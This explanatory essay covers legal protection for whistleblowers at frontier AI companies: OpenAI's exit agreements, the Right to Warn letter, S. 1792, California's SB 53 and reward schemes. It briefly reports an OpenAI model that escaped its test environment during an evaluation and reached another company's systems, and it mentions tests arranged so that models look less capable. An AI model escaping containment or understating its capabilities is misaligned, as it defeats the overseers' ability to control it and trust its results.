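# Whistleblowing at AI companies: legal protection, reporting channels, rewards and the Snowden comparison

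## What whistleblowing is, and why it became a question for AI companies

A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone able to act on it. For decades, American federal and state laws have forbidden some employers to punish whistleblowers. Since 2024, whistleblowing has also become an issue for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who work there may learn long before regulators or the public that a model is dangerous or that a safeguard does not work. Legislators wrote most whistleblower law for older industries, and it is poorly suited to people at AI companies.

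### Three routes for a report

In a hypothetical case, an engineer works at a frontier developer whose published safety policy promises to test every new model before release for whether it can give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Shortly after a launch, the engineer looks for the test results and finds none. The team was behind schedule, and a manager approved the model based on its predecessor's score. The release has caused no harm so far and may never cause any.

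*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways the engineer can report, based on who receives the report. The engineer can use an internal channel at the employer, which may be a manager, a hotline or a board committee. The engineer can also report to a public body such as a regulator, known as the receiving authority. Telling anyone else, usually the press, is public disclosure.

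Telling the company is the quickest way to get the test run, and it keeps confidential information inside the company. But the report may go to the manager who skipped the test. An authority can demand answers if it has legal power over the matter and staff who understand what the test was for. Going to a newspaper doesn't depend on the company's goodwill or the authority's competence. But published information can't be made secret again, and LawAI, in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help hostile groups or governments reproduce it.

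Retaliation means any harm that an employer does to a worker for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of shares. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation, based on what it says and who receives it. The law may therefore protect an engineer who writes to a regulator but not one who emails the same facts to a journalist. If the employer retaliates anyway, the worker typically has to sue or complain to a government agency, and may win money or get the old job back.

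### What insiders can see

Outsiders cannot tell from a released AI model whether it passed a bioweapon test or its developer skipped the test. Independent researchers can probe the model and may discover that it is dangerous, but they will not learn what anyone at the company knew before the launch. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, notes that most of what the public hears about practices at these companies comes from the companies themselves. The newsletter Transformer points out in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that some dangers may also appear while a company is still using a model internally, before outsiders have access to it. It adds that whistleblowers are probably the only way to find out whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards.

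Governments can also get information from safety evaluations before release, outside audits, registration and incident reports, but Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, observe that in mid-2025 the United States had made almost none of these compulsory. They expect whistleblowers to matter even if that changes, because whistleblowers still matter in securities trading, which regulators watch closely. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, consider employees significantly better than a hypothetical regulator at detecting AI risks, because the technology moves fast and few outsiders understand it.

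That is easier to believe of the engineer's discovery, which is a plain fact about what colleagues did, than of judgements about how dangerous a model is. Insiders disagree about those judgements, and each may see only part of the work. For example, another team might have run an equivalent test and filed it elsewhere. Whistleblower laws usually require only that the worker have reasonable cause to believe the report, so an honest mistake does not forfeit protection.

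### Where the 40% figure comes from

Advocates of whistleblowing often support their case with statistics. Ganz and Koch write that in other industries whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite a 2018 law review article, but the percentages come from a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, published in its *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016).

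ACFE collected 2,410 cases that fraud examiners had investigated in 114 countries between January 2014 and October 2015. A tip first revealed the fraud in 39.1% of cases, internal audit in 16.5% and management review in 13.4%.

Not all the tips came from whistleblowers in the usual sense. Employees supplied 51.5% of them, and customers, suppliers and others supplied much of the rest. Multiplying the employees' share by the share of frauds found through tips suggests that known employees uncovered about 20% of the frauds, or perhaps a quarter if all the anonymous tipsters (14% of the total) were employees too. That is still more than internal audit uncovered, but no more than twice as many. The figure doesn't measure the effect of legal protection, because ACFE counted tips whether or not the law protected the tipster. The closest comparison is between organisations with hotlines, which detected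 47.3% of their frauds through tips, and those without, which detected 28.2% that way. But large organisations are much more likely to have hotlines, so size may explain part of the difference.

The kind of wrongdoing matters more. Occupational fraud means an employee enriching themselves at the employer's expense, and over 83% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the organisation's assets. The company is the victim and normally wants to know. Tipsters most often told a direct supervisor or an executive, and fewer than one in ten went first to the police or a regulator. The engineer's report, by contrast, is about something the company did in its own interest. Later data are similar. CFO Brew's *Employees are key to detecting potential fraud* (2024) reports that, in that year's edition of the survey, 43% of cases were detected through tips and 14% through internal audit, and that 52%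 of tips came from employees. The survey is decent evidence that people notice things audits miss, but it can't be used to estimate how many dangers AI employees would report if the law protected them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI gave departing staff papers that included a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which they promised not to criticise the company. Piper wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that the promise lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement broke it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a researcher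 who left quietly had no complaints or had signed it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, refused. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) put it at nearly that much. Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote at the time that he was not yet sure what he would want to say about OpenAI, but that he wanted to remain able to criticise it.

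OpenAI backed down within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, and that the clause should never have been in its documents. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his apology, which includes the words "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published company documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known, including incorporation papers from April 2023 with his signature. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual, and said it would drop the language from future exit papers, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From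 Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

Ordinary confidentiality agreements, including Kokotajlo's, stayed in force. OpenAI had acted because of press coverage, not a court ruling. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law that allowed OpenAI to propose such terms had not changed, so other developers could still propose them.

### The Right to Warn letter

The debate widened beyond one company on 4 June 2024, when 11 current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Seven of the 13 gave their names. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

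The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the limits and risks of their systems, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and owe governments only weak duties to share what they know. Current and former employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the companies themselves. They asked developers to commit to four things:

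1. To make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise these concerns with the same bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
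4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth request, the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it before going public. One signatory, Saunders, distinguished trade secrets from the wider class of confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets would help a competitor copy a system, while confidential information covers anything the company has not made public. By those definitions, the news that a team skipped a safety test is confidential but hardly a trade secret.

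Critics said the letter lacked substance. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that the agreements themselves might explain the lack of detail. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond objected that the signatories focused on legal protection when they should have been discussing the ethical and social effects of AI. This complaint seems weaker, since people who are not allowed to describe what they have seen are poorly placed to lead that discussion. OpenAI defended its safety record and set up an anonymous hotline.

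### Why ordinary US law did not help

The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. This was largely true of American law in 2024.

The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. Congress has legislated industry by industry. Workers in aviation, nuclear power, mining, railways and food processing each have their own protections, but AI workers have none. Two finance laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts, cover complaints at AI companies only if they are about deceiving investors or breaking securities rules. OpenAI employees took this route in July 2024. They complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential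 information to federal authorities, and to give up rewards that Congress had intended for whistleblowers. They also argued that a company misleads its investors when it breaks its public promises on safety. Wilson and colleagues point out that, by this reasoning, employees of a company that had promised nothing would have no protection.

State law matters more in practice, especially in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to the government or inside the company. The statute is strong, but it does not cover dangers that break no law. Bommasani and colleagues give an example almost identical to the engineer's case, in which a company releases a model without following its own safety policy. This may be risky without violating any law, so in 2024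 the company could probably have dismissed the engineer lawfully.

New York and Illinois have a broader rule that protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even when no law has been broken. A federal statute uses the same test but covers only federal employees. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate public policy, but they have tended to require a specific statutory violation in these cases too, and LawAI adds that a worker can seldom predict the outcome.

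Secrecy law also makes whistleblowing harder. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has allowed people to reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A court might refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees will want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

California has since narrowed the gap with a law, SB 53, that protects some reports of catastrophic risk. Ganz and Koch give its threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill with a lower threshold, was still before Congress in August 2026.

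### Five positions

People who agree that the gap exists propose different ways to fill it. The most modest proposal is only to forbid retaliation. Bullock and Arnold argue that this places almost no burden on companies, since they need only refrain from punishing people who lawfully report.

Others would also pay whistleblowers for information through reward programmes, which are government schemes that usually pay a share of the penalty a report leads to. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people. AI staff have large sums at stake, and a right to sue may seem inadequate by comparison. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

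Opponents of paying whistleblowers fear that it would attract weak or opportunistic reports and replace conscience as a motive. None of the four requests in the Right to Warn letter was for money, and Kokotajlo was willing to take a heavy financial loss to speak. But we can infer little from his example about colleagues who weighed the same loss and kept quiet.

A fourth camp wants to keep reports inside the company as far as possible. Transformer reports that executives worry generous protections could make their firms unmanageable or protect people who leak trade secrets. Some campaigners for whistleblowers also value internal channels, but for a different reason. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, expects staff to raise most risks internally first and treats legal protection as a necessary addition.

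Finally, some people think it is acceptable for insiders to go public when official routes fail, as the letter's fourth request implies. Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international standards protect public disclosure in cases of grave or urgent danger, but they advise against writing this into an American bill because American law has no precedent for it. *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, a 2026 article in the Virginia Law Review, finds that where protection is weak, employees who go public routinely ruin their careers. Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, went public in 2013 by giving journalists classified documents about American surveillance, and releasing such documents without authorisation can be a crime.

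## The case for forbidding retaliation without paying for reports

Most reformers ask for at least a ban on retaliation. The legal think tank LawAI, the campaigners of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the senators behind the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act all want Congress to pass one. They argue that a ban would cost little, appeal to both parties and be useful whatever Congress later decides about AI. Their case is compatible with rewards for reports.

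### Why protection could come first

Most plans to regulate AI would require companies to do something, such as test their models or hire auditors. Lawmakers then have to agree on which tests work and which models are dangerous enough to need them. They can forbid retaliation without settling those questions, and companies only have to refrain from it. LawAI regards such a law mainly as a way for the government to gather information. Someone who favours strict rules can use that information to learn what they should cover, and a sceptic can use it to learn whether the alarm is justified. A scheme that pays whistleblowers a share of fines, by contrast, needs a law that imposes fines.

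Protection can also help when it is not yet clear how the law applies to a new technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. At first it was unclear whether the service was legal, and by the time courts had decided, slightly different services had appeared. Lower courts approved those services, and the Supreme Court did not reverse those rulings until 2005. In their AI example, a company's own tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks once a user gets round its safeguards. The company adds weak safeguards, releases the model anyway and misrepresents the test results in public. A prosecutor might manage to find a crime in this after a disaster, but an employee deciding whether to speak up beforehand could not count on that.

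Protection for AI whistleblowers has bipartisan support. Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the Senate bill, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, Chris Coons, said he had long worried about how much more technology companies know about the risks of their products than regulators, researchers and the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460. Obernolte does not generally favour regulation, and had been the main proponent of a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. More than 20 public interest organisations urged Congress to pass the bill in a letter of June 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. Bullock and Arnold add that two libertarian-leaning figures, Martin Casado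 of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball, reacted favourably to California's proposal to protect AI whistleblowers.

### What the federal bill would do

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a three-section bill before the U.S. Congress, covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays the person for work, so it reaches far beyond AI developers. It would cover, for example, a bank clerk who reported that the bank's lending model broke federal discrimination law.

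The worker may report any of the following, or anything that they reasonably believe to be one of them:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a lapse in security that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology

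The report can go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or a member or committee of Congress. It can also go to the worker's supervisor, or to a colleague who the worker reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The bill also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation. It does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist or a watchdog group.

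Few employers write down that they dismissed someone for making a report, so a worker's case depends heavily on who has to prove what. The bill borrows its burdens of proof from a statute for aviation workers, which uses the contributing-factor test. The worker first has to show that the report more likely than not played some part in the employer's action, even if there were other reasons. The employer can then win only by showing with "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report. Ganz and Koch recommend the same two steps as best practice.

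Suppose an engineer reports a skipped test in March and loses their job in a round of layoffs in May. The timing, plus an email from a manager complaining about the report, may be enough for the first step. The company then has to show that it would have laid the engineer off anyway, perhaps with a list it drew up in February, and the engineer wins if the evidence on that point is evenly balanced.

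Sayidali and colleagues describe a dispute in which a contributing-factor test could matter. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The test helps only people whose reports the law protects, but if hers qualified, the timing would count in her favour and OpenAI would have to support its explanation with strong evidence.

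A worker who suffers retaliation complains first to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary issues no final decision within 180 days, the worker can sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The basic time limit for suing is six years from the retaliation. But the bill adopts the procedures of the aviation statute, which gives workers only 90 days to make the initial complaint, so someone who waits a year may never reach court.

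A worker who wins a retaliation case gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. No contract can take these rights away. An employer cannot force the worker into arbitration, a private hearing that usually keeps the dispute out of public view, before the worker goes to the Labor Department or a court.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) has not become law. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and PolicySoup's tracking page lists it as still there, with no hearings or other committee work. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still negotiating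 over the defence bill on 3 December. S. 1792 will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have passed it.

In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. They noted that industry had not seriously opposed it, but warned that federal legislation is difficult in general. The bill has not passed so far. Support from both parties has made it hard to attack but has not made it urgent.

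### California's law and the Great American AI Act draft

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect at the start of 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*). It protects only those employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An early draft also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, and LawAI thought that scope was close to ideal. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

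The law also limits which dangers these employees can report. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Ganz and Koch would drop the list because a danger nobody thought to include may be just as serious.

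SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which may matter more to most staff. A developer that skips a promised test may now be breaking state law, and if it is, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee who reports it. So the engineer whom a company could probably have fired lawfully in 2024 has a much better case today, even though SB 53's own whistleblower protections don't cover that engineer.

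In June 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a wider federal proposal, the Great American AI Act. They had not formally introduced it when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described it. Section 113 of the draft (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) copies the procedure and remedies of S. 1792 almost word for word, but it defines an AI violation only as a violation of federal law, leaving out the danger test and security lapses.

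The danger test may still apply indirectly. Section 113 also protects any "lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the federal employees' whistleblower law, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers. A judge could read this as extending the test to private AI workers, or could equally decide that those paragraphs concern only government staff. The sponsors' own account, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law, which would help an employer argue for the narrow reading. Workers should not have to risk their careers on how a judge reads a cross-reference, and Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

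| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | California's SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft, section 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced May 2025, not law | In force since January 2026 | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees and independent contractors of any employer, including former ones | Employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Same as S. 1792 |
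| What they can report | Violations of federal law, unaddressed dangers, security lapses | Dangers from catastrophic risk, violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law; dangers only through an unclear cross-reference |
| Who can receive it | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Same as S. 1792 |
| Main remedies | Job back, double back pay, damages | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees | Same as S. 1792 |

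All three use the contributing-factor test. SB 53 also obliges large developers to run an anonymous internal channel.

The Great American AI Act draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Laws of general application, including section 1102.5, would survive, but SB 53 might not. The draft would at least replace SB 53's protection with another. In July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's entry on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the bill, says the sponsors left out the whistleblower protections entirely but listed SB 53 among the state laws the bill would displace. The essay calls the omission odd because the bill also creates a confidential way to report incidents, open to "a frontier developer or member of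 the public". Without those protections, an employee could lose their job after using it.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer reported in early December 2026 that neither the revised version nor two rival proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would override stronger state laws. If that remains true, California's protections should survive whichever of the three bills advances.

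### One report from three people

To see the differences, suppose that three people discover the missing bioweapon test and each writes to a federal agency about it. One is a safety researcher whose job includes running such tests, another is a product engineer, and the third is an evaluator at an outside organisation that tests the developer's models under a written but unpaid agreement. The developer is in California and large enough for SB 53 to require it to follow its own safety framework. For the last column of the table, suppose also that Congress has passed the whole Great American AI Act draft.

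| Who reports | S. 1792 | California law now | Section 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Probably protected | Protected by SB 53 | Protected |
| Product engineer | Uncertain | Protected by section 1102.5, not by SB 53 | Protected |
| Outside evaluator | Not against the developer | Not against the developer | Not against the developer |

S. 1792 would protect the researcher and the engineer surprisingly poorly, given that Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal. No federal law clearly requires a company to carry out the tests it has promised, and the bill does not cover violations of state law, so both employees would have to rely on the danger test. The researcher may know that the previous model came close to a worrying score, which makes it reasonable to believe that the new one is dangerous, but the engineer knows only that a result is missing. Under section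 113, neither would need to show danger, because another part of the same draft would make it a federal violation for a large developer to depart from its published framework.

The result changes if the company has promised nothing about the danger. LawAI imagines a model that gives very effective advice on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Conventional explosives are not on SB 53's list, and a framework written to satisfy SB 53 does not have to mention them. A safety researcher who reported the problem would probably have no protection in California, even if hundreds of lives were at risk. S. 1792 would probably protect the report if the company had failed to deal with the danger. Whether Section 113 would protect it depends on the cross-reference. A danger test is therefore most useful for risks that neither lawmakers nor companies have written down.

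### Is "danger" too vague?

A danger test is weak because AI researchers disagree, sometimes by a factor of a thousand, about how likely a given model is to cause serious harm. A company might fear that every such disagreement will become a protected disclosure, leaving it unable to dismiss a researcher who repeatedly loses these arguments. Researchers fear that they will be fired and a judge will then find their concerns speculative.

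Both fears have some basis, but the phrase is not new. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a critique of the bill, written for AIWI and another policy group, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note that the phrase comes from the law for federal employees and that courts have been ruling on it for three decades. In one case, *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. Harm that could come about only in improbable circumstances did not qualify. Gitau and colleagues add that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic.

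Workers also need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, which Ganz and Koch define as one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. Judges can assess this more easily than whether a model will one day help a terrorist. They can ask whether the researcher had test results and whether qualified colleagues drew the same conclusion. If the belief is mistaken, the damage is limited because the information has gone only to officials or other people in the company.

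A numerical threshold looks more precise but may be harder to use. To meet SB 53's threshold, an employee has to judge whether a possible accident would seriously hurt more than 50 people or only, say, 40, and few safety tests produce that kind of estimate.

These replies address the company's fear better than the researcher's. Existing decisions mostly concern familiar hazards, for which people have some idea how often harm follows. Bullock and Arnold accept that the bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. Sayidali and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They ask whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. Even with a danger test, the answer would depend on what the employee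 knew. An employee who had found the weak point in the test environment could have described a specific danger, but one who merely thought that models would escape sooner or later probably could not.

S. 1792 protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, while the federal employees' law protects reports of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the words about failure to respond. They argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They expect courts to need years to work out what "appropriately" means.

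The first part of that criticism seems overstated. The bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that they are reporting a violation, and this applies to the company's response as much as to the danger, so the worker would not have to prove that the response was bad. But the wording may also fail to protect a researcher who finds a danger and tells a manager the same afternoon, because the company has not yet had time to respond and so there is no failure to report. Most people raise a problem with their manager first, so this is the report that the law most needs to cover. Deleting the words would solve both problems.

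### Four gaps and the proposed repairs

Some supporters of S. 1792 have identified several groups it would leave unprotected. Outside evaluators are the clearest case. They may see that a developer has published only the flattering results, or has arranged a test so that a model looks less capable than it is. The bill would stop an evaluator's own employer from punishing them for reporting this, but not the developer, which does not pay the evaluator and so is not their employer. The developer could cut off the evaluator's access or end its agreement with their organisation, and other evaluators would notice.

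Gitau and colleagues propose to protect anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and to ban retaliation by any company that can influence that person's work under a contract. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud, but the Labor Department read it narrowly. According to Gitau and colleagues, more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later ruled that it also covered employees of contractors. AI legislators could avoid repeating the mistake. Avoiding it matters even more for the draft Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to give licensed auditors access to their records and systems but would not protect those auditors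 from retaliation by the developers.

Safety researchers face a subtler problem, because their employer pays them to find dangers. Lawyers call a report made in the course of one's work "duty speech". Ganz and Koch warn that an employer can argue that a researcher who made such a report was doing their job, not whistleblowing. S. 1792 protects information given to a supervisor and makes no exception for routine work, so a court might well reject the argument. Ganz and Koch would remove the doubt by protecting duty speech explicitly. This is particularly important for SB 53, which protects only people who work on risk and would protect almost nobody if their ordinary reports did not count.

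A more practical worry is that S. 1792 promises twice the lost back pay but does not specify whether this includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as thin and contested, and cite *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages. An Anthropic engineer on the median pay of about $557,000, half of it in shares, who is out of work for a year would receive about $557,000 if only salary counts and over $1.1 million if shares count too. The smaller award only matches what the engineer would have earned anyway, so the doubling, which is meant to deter the employer, has no effect. An engineer who joined just before the company's value rose could lose unvested shares worth several years' salary and recover little of their value. Gitau and colleagues would add equity to the definition of back pay, which seems a simple and worthwhile change.

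For workers on visas, winning money later may not help much. Many people at frontier developers hold an H-1B or a similar visa that depends on their employer. An H-1B holder who loses a job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, while the Labor Department has 180 days to decide the complaint, so the worker might have to leave before getting an answer. Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing a visa petition because of a report should count as retaliation. A worker who made a credible case would receive permission to work and protection from removal when filing the complaint, rather than after winning it. Both would last for up to two years and be renewable while the complaint was pending. The proposal would also involve the Department of Homeland Security and immigration law, so the bill could lose some of its Republican support.

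Their other amendments would strengthen the bill but make it less modest. One would forbid agreements that discourage reporting, as an SEC rule already does in finance. S. 1792 only makes such agreements unenforceable, and a departing employee who reads a lifelong promise of silence may not know that it is void. Another would protect people who go public after official channels have failed or when danger is imminent, unless the information is classified. Ganz and Koch, two of the critique's four authors, advised against such a rule in their own guide, published the same month.

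Gitau and colleagues would also fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, so a company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $50 million. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison, for up to five years if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. Such penalties would cost a company nothing if it did not retaliate, but they would give industry a reason to start opposing the bill.

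A further amendment would also affect honest employers. It would presume that any dismissal or demotion within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer could show otherwise, as a California law already does. This is a sensible response to suspicious timing for most workers, but a safety researcher may report dangers every week as part of the job. If the law also protected this duty speech, the presumption would apply to almost any dismissal of such a researcher, including one for poor work. Congress could avoid this by protecting routine reports without applying the presumption to them, and workers could still rely on the contributing-factor test.

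## The case for a government office that pays for information

Even a well-drafted ban on retaliation does little more than return whistleblowers to the position they would be in if they had kept quiet. They still face months of stress and may lose in court, so an employee who cared only about money would say nothing. Supporters of reward programmes want the government to pay for useful reports, as it already does in finance and public contracting. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) propose a central office that would investigate reports about AI companies and pay people whose information led to a penalty.

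### How the SEC and the False Claims Act pay

The usual model is the SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Suppose a sales manager at a listed software company discovers that executives have been inventing customers.

1. The manager sends the SEC a tip and swears that it is true. The tip must contain original information, such as the manager's own knowledge of the fake contracts. A lawyer can submit it so that the manager stays anonymous.
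2. SEC staff review the tip and, if it looks credible, investigate. They can compel the company to hand over documents, which the manager could not do.
3. The SEC wins its case or the company settles, and the company pays. Only cases with penalties above $1 million qualify for an award.
4. The manager applies for an award, which the SEC sets at 10–30% of the money collected. On a penalty of $20 million, that is between $2 million and $6 million.

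Penalties finance the fund that pays the awards, so Congress doesn't have to vote money for them. In an *Issue Brief* on a related bill, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes some safeguards against abuse. The SEC bans people who file frivolous reports and gives credit to those who first raise the problem inside the company. Whistleblowers can still collect an award if their internal complaint leads the company to report itself.

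The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, works through the courts. Its qui tam rule lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what is recovered, but only if the defendant cheated the government out of money. The whistleblower files the lawsuit in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If it does, the whistleblower normally receives 15–25% of the proceeds, and a whistleblower who continues alone and wins receives 25–30%. Defendants owe three times the government's loss, so a contractor that overcharged by $10 million could owe $30 million, of which the whistleblower would get at least $4.5 million.

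According to Lawfare, the main difference is that the agency investigates and collects the penalty under the SEC model, while the individual sues under qui tam. A tipster gets nothing if the SEC ignores a good tip, but a qui tam plaintiff can go ahead without the government. The SEC model still seems better suited to AI, because a lawsuit eventually becomes public and could reveal the details of a dangerous capability.

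Congress designed neither scheme for AI safety. The engineer who finds that a bioweapon test is missing could use the False Claims Act if the developer had sold the model to a federal agency and falsely assured the agency that it had run the test. The SEC might pay if the developer had given investors the same assurance. The law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) already warns businesses about SEC scrutiny of what they say about AI and about Justice Department incentives to report outside the company. But if the developer had said nothing about the test, the engineer would probably get nothing from either scheme.

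### The proposed AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. Their own recommendations draw on economic research and on 30 well-known whistleblowing cases. They imagine an office that serves the whole industry and could help to enforce domestic AI rules, export controls or international agreements. They make ten recommendations:

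1. **Pay a large share of the penalty.** The SEC's 10–30% is the starting point, but AI staff may be giving up unusually lucrative careers, so the share might need to be higher.
2. **Set penalties high enough to cancel the gain from breaking the law.** Otherwise a company can treat the penalty as a business expense.
3. **Forbid retaliation.** Fear of it discourages reports. Ideally the government would enforce the ban itself without waiting for the worker to sue.
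4. **Offer witness protection** when someone threatens violence. Four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats.
5. **Accept anonymous tips**, through a lawyer or an online platform, since an employer can't easily punish someone it can't identify.
6. **Secure the office's own computers**, because a breach could expose everyone who had relied on that anonymity.
7. **Give the office enough staff and money.** If it overlooks true tips, a reward becomes less likely and fewer people report. If it punishes companies on false ones, they have less reason to obey the law.
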